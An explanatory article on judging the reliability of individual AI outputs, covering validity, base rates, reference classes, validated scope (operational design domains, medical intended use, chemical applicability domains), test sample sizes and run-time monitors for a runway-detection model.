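# Judging whether an AI output is reliable in context, and whether to act on it or review it first

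## What does it mean for an AI output to be reliable in a particular case?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input, such as a photograph of an eye, a job application or a question typed into a chat window. It produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a score, a few paragraphs of text, or an action like sending an email. Most AI systems today learned to do this from many examples, not from rules written by a programmer, so developers can't tell from the code whether the next output will be right. They test the systems instead. Many organisations also appoint an overseer, a person who judges the system's outputs and can reject, correct or stop them.

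*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and stepping in when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. In the least demanding form it describes, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A harder form requires the overseer to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Often the decision concerns a single output. A radiologist looking at a head scan that a program has flagged for bleeding has to decide about that scan, but almost all the evidence about the program comes from other people's scans.

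### Correct, accurate, reliable, valid

In ordinary use, "reliable" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a clinic has a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye.

An output is correct if it matches the facts, as when the program reports disease and the patient has it. The overseer would most like to know whether the output is correct, but usually cannot know this when deciding, since a clinic that already had the answer would not need the program. An output can also be correct by luck, just as a coin toss gives the correct diagnosis half the time.

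Accuracy describes how a system performs on a particular test. Developers run the system on a test set, a collection of inputs for which somebody has already supplied the right answers, and count how often its outputs match them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The second part of that definition matters in medicine, where the accepted answers are often the opinions of specialists, who sometimes disagree.

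Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide large differences between types of cases. Suppose one in ten photographs in a test set is blurred. A program that is right on 94% of both the sharp and the blurred photographs scores 94% overall, but so does one that is right on 99% of the sharp photographs and 49% of the blurred ones. An overseer checking a blurred photograph would want to know which of these programs the clinic uses.

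The standard that NIST follows defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and "under given conditions". The program with the lopsided record may well be reliable on sharp photographs, but it is no better than the coin on blurred ones. A claim of reliability therefore has no definite content unless it states the conditions. This matters in practice because models often reach impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in real settings, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*.

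Finally, an interpretation is valid if the output means what the user takes it to mean. Suppose the program reports no retinopathy and a nurse tells the patient that her eyes are healthy. The output may be correct, and the program accurate and reliable, but the nurse's conclusion doesn't follow because the program does not check for glaucoma. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interpret outputs correctly, but people pay less attention to interpretation when a program has a good test score.

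The reliability of a system in use can therefore depend on who reads its output. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss a rescue robot that police might steer through a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that it is a door beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, partly because the figure deserves only as much trust as its calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right). Schmidt and Blatt separate "computer reliability", the system's tendency to produce correct results, from "human-computer reliability", the tendency of the person using it to end up with true beliefs. Human-computer reliability can differ between two users who see the same label. Their argument is conceptual and does not rest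 on an experiment, but it is hard to see how a test of the software alone could show what its users will believe.

### Which kind of case is this?

Reliability is a tendency that can be seen only over repeated cases, and a single output happens only once. Anyone who calls one output reliable is therefore making a claim about a kind of case it belongs to, and every output belongs to many kinds.

Philosophers met this difficulty in process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its early formulation in 1979, already recognised the problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998) stated it in full in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, a woman named Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon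 and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. She is plainly justified, but the theory has to specify which process must be reliable. She formed the belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also formed it by going from a characteristically maple-like visual experience to the judgment "maple", which is more reliable still. And she formed it by classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window glass, and people generally classify trees behind solid obstructions badly. All three descriptions are true of the same event, but they give different answers about how reliable the process was.

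This is the generality problem. Conee and Feldman say that a solution has to be a principled rule, rather than a choice made case by case to fit a verdict already reached. They look for such a rule in common sense, science and context, and find none.

Common sense sorts processes into too many types, and those types are too broad. A hasty glance can reliably tell someone that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Science also supplies many types, since one act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, an organic and a perceptual process. The appeal to context is more promising. Mark Heller had argued that people use the word "reliable" every day without confusion because the situation makes clear what they mean. Conee and Feldman agree that context helps to set how reliable a thing must be to be called reliable, but they deny that it normally picks out the type of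 process. Context can do so if the speaker has just listed the options, as when the owner of an old car names three ways of starting it and then uses one, but most conversations contain no such list.

One of their objections to Heller largely carries over to AI. Smith identifies a bird by its song after a brief glimpse of it in bad light. Jones assumes she relied on the glimpse and judges her belief unjustified. An overseer can likewise be wrong about which process produced an AI output. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites work by Zech and colleagues on programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The programs' performance varied from hospital to hospital, and there was evidence that they could exploit information specific to the hospital. A doctor may assume that such a program reached its output by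 reading the lungs when it did so by recognising the hospital, a process whose record elsewhere could be quite different.

Conee and Feldman concluded that reliabilism looks hopeless. Michael Bishop replied that the generality problem afflicts every plausible theory of justification, at least where people reflect on how reliable their own reasoning is. Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answered that some theories escape it. The dispute remains open, but an overseer has to judge outputs before it is settled. Someone who reasons "this output came from a reliable process, so I may believe it" is reflecting in the way Bishop describes, and has to say which process they mean.

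Statisticians call this difficulty the reference-class problem. They estimate the probability of a single event by counting how often such events happen in a class of similar cases, and the answer depends on which class they choose. In an invented example, 400 of the retinal program's 500 positive results (80%) were right among people who had had diabetes for twenty years, and 80 of 200 (40%) were right among photographs from a portable camera. The current patient has had diabetes for twenty years, and the nurse used the portable camera. If only ten of the earlier positive results fitted both descriptions and nobody recorded them separately, the program could have been right about all ten or wrong about all ten, and both percentages would still be true. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages which one to use, or whether the answer lies between them.

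Treating the probability as only a degree of belief does not help much. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) considers this proposal in medicine and argues that it misidentifies the problem, because the doctor still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape the belief.

The usual answer is to take the narrowest class that still holds enough cases. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the patient but leaves fewer of them to count, and small counts can mislead. For example, a program that is right three times in four will produce ten correct outputs in a row about one time in eighteen. The overseer also cannot narrow the class by every feature at once, so they have to choose features based on some idea of what causes the errors. If blurry images cause them, the camera matters more than how long the patient has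 had diabetes. Judging this takes knowledge of eyes and cameras, which the two percentages do not provide. An organisation that handles thousands of cases can instead get the missing statistic by having a specialist check the next hundred patients who fit both descriptions.

### What the output can support

By choosing the right class, the overseer learns how often outputs like this one are right, but not what they are right about. Mukundan and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring system trained to predict how long employees stay in a job. An employer gets a low forecast for an applicant, reads it as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the application. Mukundan and colleagues count three separate steps: applying a pattern found in other people to this applicant, attributing a personal quality to the applicant, and choosing an action. Even if the system accurately predicts how long people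 stay, that doesn't establish that it measures diligence or that rejection is justified. They then distinguish three kinds of validity, and the hiring system can fail on each.

A system has construct validity if it assesses the property it is supposed to assess. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI, distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. For example, accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions is a criterion, while "mathematical reasoning" is a construct. Judging diligence, a construct, from months in a job, a criterion, requires a definition of diligence and evidence that the months track it. How long people stay in a job also reflects working conditions and outside opportunities, as well as character. More employment records of the same kind won't supply the missing evidence if "diligent people stay" and "people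 without other offers stay" fit them equally well.

The hiring case is hypothetical, but the mistake does occur. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a general-purpose GPT-4 interface did better during practice, but did worse once it was removed than students who had never had it. Anyone who treated the practice scores as a measure of learning would have wrongly concluded that the interface helped students learn. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed the harm.

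Internal validity is the extent to which the evidence supports the relationship that the user asserts, within the setting where the evidence arose. Suppose graduates of famous universities get better ratings from their managers. They may also come from advantaged families and get better assignments. A model that omits assignments will attribute part of their effect to the degree. The pattern can still be good enough for forecasting inside that firm, as Mukundan and colleagues grant, but it is poor evidence that these graduates are more diligent. The records are also incomplete, because an employer observes job performance mainly for the people it hired. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets does not expose such faults, because both sets contain them.

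Evidence has external validity if it carries over to the people, times and places where the system will run. A model built on the records of warehouse staff in a boom may fail with office staff in a recession, even if everyone interpreted the evidence from the original setting correctly. In the companion guidance to its framework, NIST advises organisations to assess the external validity of all their measurements.

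An employer can fix part of this problem by claiming less. If it wants staff who stay, it can say so without mentioning diligence. It would still have to show that the forecast holds for these applicants and that staying is a fair ground for selection. Validity in this sense applies to a particular claim and use, so the same system can support one conclusion but not another. Retinal screening has stronger support. Diabetic retinopathy has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks on the retina, and Gulshan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program could detect the cases that need referral with high sensitivity and specificity, measured against the judgment of ophthalmologists. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as support for using the program for detection, but they treat its ability to guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic as a further claim that needs its own evidence.

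### What a positive result is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Both describe how the tool performs given the patient's true condition. The overseer has the tool's output and wants to infer the patient's true condition from it. That also requires the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people the tool is used on.

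Suppose a retinal screening tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and two clinics each screen 10,000 patients with it.

| | Clinic where 10% have the disease | Clinic where 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged wrongly | 450 | 495 |
| Positive results that are right | 900 of 1,350 (67%) | 90 of 585 (15%) |
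| Negative results that are right | 8,550 of 8,650 (98.8%) | 9,405 of 9,415 (99.9%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

The tool is the same in both columns. Where one patient in ten has the disease, two positive results in three are right. Where one in a hundred has it, more than five in six are false alarms, because the healthy patients are so numerous that even a 5% error rate among them swamps the true cases. Overall accuracy gives no warning of this and even rises slightly. (A tool that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate in the second clinic and would find no disease at all.)

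As a formula, the chance that a positive result is right equals

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The tool flags 90% of patients who have the disease and 5% of those who don't, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 18. If one patient in 10 has the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If one in 100 has it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:11, a probability of 15%. A positive result is equally likely to be right or wrong when about one patient in 19 has the disease.

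The calculation assumes that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics. Often they are not, which is another problem of external validity. A clinic with few sick patients may also have milder cases, which are harder to see, or a different camera.

The base rate depends on which class of people someone chooses to calculate it for. A patient at the clinic where 1% have the disease might belong to a group in which 10% do, such as people with twenty years of badly controlled diabetes. If the tool works equally well in that group, the probability that she has the disease after a positive result is 15% using the clinic's base rate and 67% using the group's. Here the narrower class seems clearly better, provided that the 10% comes from enough patients. An overseer who knows only the tool's published sensitivity and specificity cannot work out either probability.

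### The overseer's two questions

In practice, the overseer first has to decide whether the case lies inside the system's validated scope, the range of inputs, settings and uses for which there is test evidence that it performs well enough. This applies the reference-class question, which here is whether anyone has tested the system on this kind of case, for the claim the user now wants to make. The overseer also has to decide whether to use the output as it stands (direct action) or have a person or another system check it before anyone relies on it (intermediate review).

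Knowing whether a case is inside a tool's validated scope does not settle whether to act on the output without review. Suppose the validation of the screening tool covered the clinic where 1% have the disease. A positive result there is inside the scope, but it is probably wrong, so starting treatment because of it would be reckless. Asking a specialist to look at the photograph is sensible and costs less than treatment. A program that suggests titles for holiday photographs can fail on an unusual picture outside its scope, but nobody needs to check the title first.

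Whether an output counts as reliable therefore depends a lot on what happens if it is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the moral stakes help determine how often a process must give true results to count as reliable, and that false positives and false negatives may need separate limits. The screening tool shows why. In the low-prevalence clinic, 99.9% of its negative results are right, but it still misses one sick patient in ten. If the clinic sends everyone with a negative result home unchecked, that includes the ten sick patients the tool missed.

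## How is the validated scope of an AI system defined?

An overseer can check whether a case falls within a system's validated scope only if someone has written that scope down. A test result alone is not enough. A nurse who knows only that the clinic's retinal program "detects diabetic retinopathy with 90% sensitivity" cannot tell whether that figure applies to a pregnant patient or to a photograph from a borrowed camera.

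### What a scope statement contains

A usable statement covers at least the eight items in this table, which describes an invented retinal program.

| Item | Entry | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect diabetic retinopathy that needs referral | A check for glaucoma |
| Population | Adults with diabetes | A 12-year-old with diabetes |
| Input type and quality | Colour photographs with the optic disc and the centre of the retina in focus | A blurred photograph |
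| Equipment | One named desktop camera | A portable camera |
| Setting | Routine screening in general practice | An emergency eye clinic |
| Users | Staff who have completed the camera training | An untrained temporary worker |
| Software version | 3.2 | 3.3, installed last week |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, earlier eye surgery | An adult with diabetes who had eye surgery last year |

Users should be able to check each entry in the validated scope before they rely on the output. "Good-quality images" is a poor entry because two nurses can disagree about what it means. The software version is easy to forget, but it matters because retraining a program can raise its average performance and still make it fail on inputs it used to handle well. Exclusions need their own line because they rule out people who satisfy every other entry.

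Including an entry in a scope statement does not validate it, since a developer can declare that a program works on children without having tested it on any. Engineers, medical-device makers and chemists have each developed their own way of writing scope statements.

### Operating conditions in driving and aviation

Developers of automated vehicles describe scope as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is specified to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition for driving that includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a manufacturer might specify a lane-keeping system for motorways with painted lane markings, in daylight, at up to 130 km/h.

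Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation and the car industry use the term "operational design domain" (ODD) differently. In the car industry, the ODD describes the whole system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper on machine learning, calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and keeps "ODD" for the machine-learning component inside it. The component's ODD can have narrower limits, such as stricter weather conditions. It can also include conditions that would not be listed for an aircraft, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration. An aircraft can therefore be within its limits while the component that processes its camera images is outside its own, so a pilot who hears that a landing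 is "inside the ODD" needs to know whether the term refers to the aircraft or the component.

Limits also depend on each other. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. Separate ranges for speed and visibility would permit every combination of the two, including unintended ones. EASA's guidance therefore lets the range of one parameter vary with the value of another. Christensen and colleagues consider some of these connections almost impossible to define beforehand, particularly those involving weather.

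An ODD describes the conditions the developers designed for, so they can write it before running any tests. EASA ties the ODD to evidence by asking developers to collect training and test data that match it and to verify that the data are complete and representative.

### Intended use in medicine

Makers of medical devices start with the intended use, which is the purpose they offer the device for, and the "indications for use", which name the condition and the patients it covers. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. Its indications covered adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and specified a single camera, the Topcon NW400.

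A doctor can compare a patient with this description without knowing anything about machine learning. But two patients who fit it equally well can still have very different images, for example if one has a cataract that clouds the photograph. An engineer writing an ODD for the same program would probably list image contrast, but might not think to ask whether the patient already had a diagnosis. A good scope statement needs to describe both the patient and the image.

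### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have the most explicit method for judging a single output. They use (quantitative) structure–activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs, to predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators may rely on such a prediction when nobody has tested the chemical itself.

In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five things that should accompany a model offered to regulators. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* call for a defined endpoint (the property the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain of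 applicability is needed because these models simplify, so each predicts reliably only for some types of structure, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions in certain conditions, and has assessors examine each prediction separately. They check that the input was correct, that the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that it suits the regulatory purpose. If an assessor's version of the model differs from the documented one, they investigate any differences in its outputs.

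The OECD framework separates domain from reliability, a distinction that is useful well beyond chemistry. A substance can lie inside the domain and still get a doubtful prediction, for example because the model did badly on similar substances. Some models search a molecule for fragments associated with harm. When such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless or may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned. For borderline substances, which nobody can place clearly inside or outside the domain, acceptance of the prediction depends on the reliability check.

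Chemists often draw the boundary of the domain with leverage, a quantity from regression statistics that *Probing the origins of human acetylcholinesterase inhibition via QSAR modeling* describes as the most common approach. They first describe each chemical by p numbers, called descriptors, such as its molecular weight and its solubility. They put the n training chemicals into a table X with one row per chemical, plus a column of ones for the model's constant term. For a new chemical with descriptors x, the leverage is

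h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x,

where the prime mark means swapping rows and columns. A chemical near the centre of the training data has a low leverage. The value rises as the chemical moves away from the centre, and it rises faster in directions where the training chemicals vary little.

The usual warning limit is h* = 3(p + 1)/n, which is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals. With 5 descriptors (p) and 200 training chemicals (n), the average is 0.03 and the limit is 0.09. If the descriptors are uncorrelated, a chemical that is average on four of them reaches the limit when it lies about 4.1 standard deviations from the mean on the fifth. A chemical that lies only about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean on all five also reaches the limit.

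Leverage measures a chemical's distance from the training data, not the error in its prediction. The formula does not use the measured toxicities, so shuffling them at random among the 200 chemicals and refitting the model would make the model useless but leave every leverage unchanged. A chemical close to the centre of the training data can also get a wrong prediction, because a small change in structure sometimes has a large effect on toxicity.

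Distance from the training data may also add little error. In ordinary linear regression, the typical prediction error is proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage, provided the relationship between descriptors and toxicity stays linear. At the warning limit, the typical error is then only about 4% larger than at the centre. The larger danger is that the relationship changes outside the training data, for example because a different toxic mechanism takes over, and leverage cannot detect that. For this reason, *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship Model for HCVNS5B inhibitors* recommends considering leverage together with the residual, the gap between the predicted and measured values. But a new chemical has no measured value, so an assessor has to use the model's errors for similar chemicals instead.

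### The declared domain, the data and the model

An input can fall inside the ODD but outside the applicability domain, or the reverse, because the ODD comes from a specification and the applicability domain comes from training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three sets of inputs. The declared domain (their ODD) contains the inputs that meet the specification. The data distribution contains the inputs that resemble the training data. The model scope contains the inputs on which this particular model is correct, so two models trained for the same task will have different scopes. Nobody can map the model scope completely, since that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

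One example is a model that finds the runway in camera images taken during landing. Its declared domain includes a "landing cone", which limits the aircraft's position and attitude (how it is tilted and turned).

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
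| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be in the landing cone of only one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without bad weather.

An image taken five miles out violates the specification, regardless of the model's output. An approach over snow on a clear day meets the specification, but the model may do badly if its training images show no snow. Dario and colleagues call such inputs out-of-distribution threats. The model may also handle the snow correctly, so a rule that rejects everything unfamiliar would discard a correct output. The model can also fail on an image that meets the specification and looks just like the training data. These in-distribution errors are the hardest for an overseer to deal with, because nothing about the conditions indicates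 a problem, and Dario and colleagues say that their causes can rarely be understood.

The model scope only partly overlaps the data distribution. Dario and colleagues draw the data distribution inside the declared domain, reasoning that developers generally collect data to match a specification. In their own dataset, however, only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) met the specification, and they removed the rest before training. Their check covered only the landing cone, because the image records contained no information about weather or lighting.

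The model was also only slightly more accurate on images that met the specification. Dario and colleagues report that it made an error on about 20% of the test images inside the landing cone and about 22% of those outside it. They built this small model to illustrate a method and judged it strictly, so the error rates themselves mean little for real aircraft. But an overseer who knew only that an image was inside the cone would have known almost nothing about whether the output was right.

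The validated scope is different from all three sets, because it reaches only as far as the test evidence does.

### How much testing a scope claim needs

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of cases of some kind. The chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the program fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 support less than 0.1%.

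The count applies separately to each combination of conditions. If the retinal program's scope covers three cameras, two age groups and two levels of image sharpness, there are 12 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in each takes about 3,600 clean cases in total. Adding another two-way distinction doubles that number. Only patients with retinopathy can show whether the program misses the disease, and in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, staff would have to photograph about 30,000 people to find 300 of them.

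To pass such a test, a program has to fail much less often than the claim allows. A program that fails on 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance of handling all 3,600 without a failure, it could fail no more than about once in 34,000 cases.

Testers can plan for some failures instead, but then they need more cases. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for this:

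n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the testers expect. The risk of rejecting a program that fails at the expected rate is α, and the risk of accepting one that fails at the highest acceptable rate is β. The z values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for a risk of 5%). If the expected rate is 0.5%, the highest acceptable rate is 1% and both risks are 5%, the testers need about 3,100 cases per condition, or roughly 37,500 for all 12.

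An easier and reasonable option is to narrow the claim to the conditions that passed, but some may pass by luck. If the program fails on 1% of cases in all 12 conditions, there is about a 45% chance that at least one condition will show no failures in 300 cases and be wrongly included in the scope. Testing the passing conditions again on new cases reduces this risk.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and large test sets often contain fewer independent cases than they seem. Dario and colleagues kept all images of the same runway together when they set aside training images for validation, because such images are so alike. Their test set had 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If failures depend mainly on the runway, for example on worn markings, the number of independent cases is closer to 79. Even a perfect score would then be consistent with failures on almost 4% of runways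 (3/79), whereas 3/2,212 would suggest a bound of 0.14%.

### Weak groups behind a good average

Few developers test every condition to this standard. Most report an average, which depends on the mix of cases in the test. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but if they had reported cats and dogs separately, the customer could have calculated the accuracy to expect from the local mix.

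Even with the right mix, an average can hide poor performance on one group, as it did with the blurred retinal photographs. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway sets a limit of one miss in 100 million for a system that detects people on the tracks. The system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit permits and 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300 million cases per group without a miss, far more than anyone could stage on real tracks.

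A test can miss even fairly common errors in small groups of patients. If 20 of the 1,000 patients in a test have had eye surgery, and the program gets all 20 right, it could still be failing on up to 14% of such patients. A report of "no errors among patients with earlier eye surgery" would be true but would only weakly support including them in the scope.

Testers also have to decide which groups to examine, which is the reference-class problem again. Wiesbrock's rule is to divide the cases until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a group. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as practical.

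### Modelling the conditions, or deriving them from data

Wiesbrock's main proposal is to attach probabilities to the ODD. The modeller lists what can occur, such as types of railway line, weather and signals, and estimates how common each is. They then describe how these depend on each other, for example that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves than urban ones. Software turns this into a full probability model and draws test cases from it, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. Testers can also use the model to reweight old results, as in the cats and dogs example.

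The results can be no more accurate than the probabilities. In the railway example, Wiesbrock fills several gaps by assuming that all options are equally likely, and does not account for drivers slowing down near a crossing. A detailed trial on a real AI system, with a comparison against conventional testing, is still to come. A representative sample also contains few rare cases, so it is better for estimating the overall failure rate than for making claims about each condition. To support claims about each condition, testers have to sample within each one and then use the probabilities to calculate the average.

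Christensen and colleagues work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from records of past operation. Each recorded situation gets a bell-shaped zone of influence, which is strongest at the situation itself and fades with distance. A new situation's affinity, its degree of membership in the domain, combines all these influences:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

If only two recorded situations are close enough to matter, with influences of 0.5 and 0.6, the affinity is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar situations, such as 10%. Developers can also supply situations they know to be outside the domain, and the method then shrinks the zones near them.

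This method follows the data much more closely than a convex hull, the tightest outward-curving boundary around them. In a test on aircraft collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the data and checked how often each method wrongly counted situations from that region as inside the boundary. The convex hull wrongly included 55% of them and the new method 4%, or 0.6% once it had examples from the excluded region.

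They also compared derived domains with the known ones for a vertical and a horizontal collision-avoidance system. More than 99% of the situations that the method placed inside a domain were inside it. With the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, however, the method recognised only 59% of the known vertical domain and 46% of the horizontal one, because the 10% guarantee covers situations like those in the recorded data, which did not reach large parts of either domain.

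Missing valid situations makes a system less useful, but including unsafe ones is a more serious limitation. The method finds where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues are clear that this does not show where operation is safe. If pilots regularly flew in a dangerous condition, the records, and so the derived domain, would include it. The method is also untested on operating conditions that differ from those in the records, and on records with wrong labels. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, alongside expert judgment.

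## How can an overseer tell whether the current input is inside the scope?

A written scope is useful only if each new input is compared with it. People can do part of this by eye, but a camera on a landing aircraft produces images faster than anyone could inspect them, so engineers add run-time monitors, programs that accept or reject each case while the system is working. Dario and colleagues, who built the runway detector, sort these into three types. A condition monitor compares measured operating conditions with those specified in the ODD. A familiarity monitor tests whether the input resembles the training data. A failure monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model or in its output.

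### Rules on measured conditions

A condition monitor is a list of rules. In the runway case, it reads the aircraft's position and attitude from navigation sensors and checks them against the landing cone. It can do this before the model runs, and engineers can verify and certify it because its rules are explicit.

Some systems show the user the result of the scope check as a validity flag. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Its specification requires it to output "validity=True" when the parameters are inside the operational design domain (ODD) and "validity=False" otherwise. The ODD's rules can combine parameters, for example by requiring one to be below a limit while another is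 above a different limit. Engineers can also set the limits tighter than the sensors' full range where training data are thin or the model behaves poorly, so the flag can reflect some of the model's known weaknesses.

The crew should disregard the estimate when the flag reads "False", but "True" means only that the inputs satisfied the rules. On 2,110 test samples the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, inside the 3% limit, but a single estimate can be much further off while the flag still reads "True". Valot and colleagues report tests of the estimator's accuracy, numerical stability and speed, but none of the flag.

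A condition monitor also misses conditions that nobody measures. Without weather records, the monitor in the runway case would accept a foggy image if the aircraft was in the right place.

### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

A familiarity monitor can detect fog without a weather report, because fog changes the image. The monitor in the runway experiment computes four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of each number across the training images and marked the extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects any image with at least one extreme value.

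This design is deliberately simple. It tests each number separately, so it accepts an unusual combination of four ordinary values. It also doesn't check what the picture shows, and a truck parked on the runway would barely change the average brightness.

### Signs of failure inside the model

A failure monitor checks what the model computes. The monitor in this experiment takes the numbers from the last layer before the output for each runway the model detects. Dario and colleagues had collected that layer's numbers for correct detections in the training images, grouped them and drawn a box around each group. The monitor flags a detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

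They used only correct detections because Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had found, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, that misclassified training images stretched the boxes. An image classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

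Other failure monitors check the output for consistency, for example by looking for objects that appear and disappear between video frames. Some use the model's own confidence score. Developers can also train a monitor on known failures, as *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does to predict when an object detector has missed a person. All of these monitors miss errors that leave the model's internal numbers and output looking just as they do when the model is right.

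### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues ran the monitors, alone and together, on 2,212 synthetic test images, each showing one runway. The model made an error on 20.2% of them. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Condition | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
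| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Failure | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Condition + familiarity | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Condition + failure | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Familiarity + failure | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the three monitors caught about 215 errors, nearly half of the total, and missed about 232 (10.5% of all images). They also rejected about 688 images (31.1%) on which the model was right.

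The result looks weaker from the overseer's side, because an accepted image deserved only slightly more trust than an unchecked one. The monitors accepted 59.2% of the images, and the model was wrong on 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% when there was no monitor. Fewer errors got through mainly because the monitors rejected so many images. Their rejections removed errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have removed errors on 8.2%.

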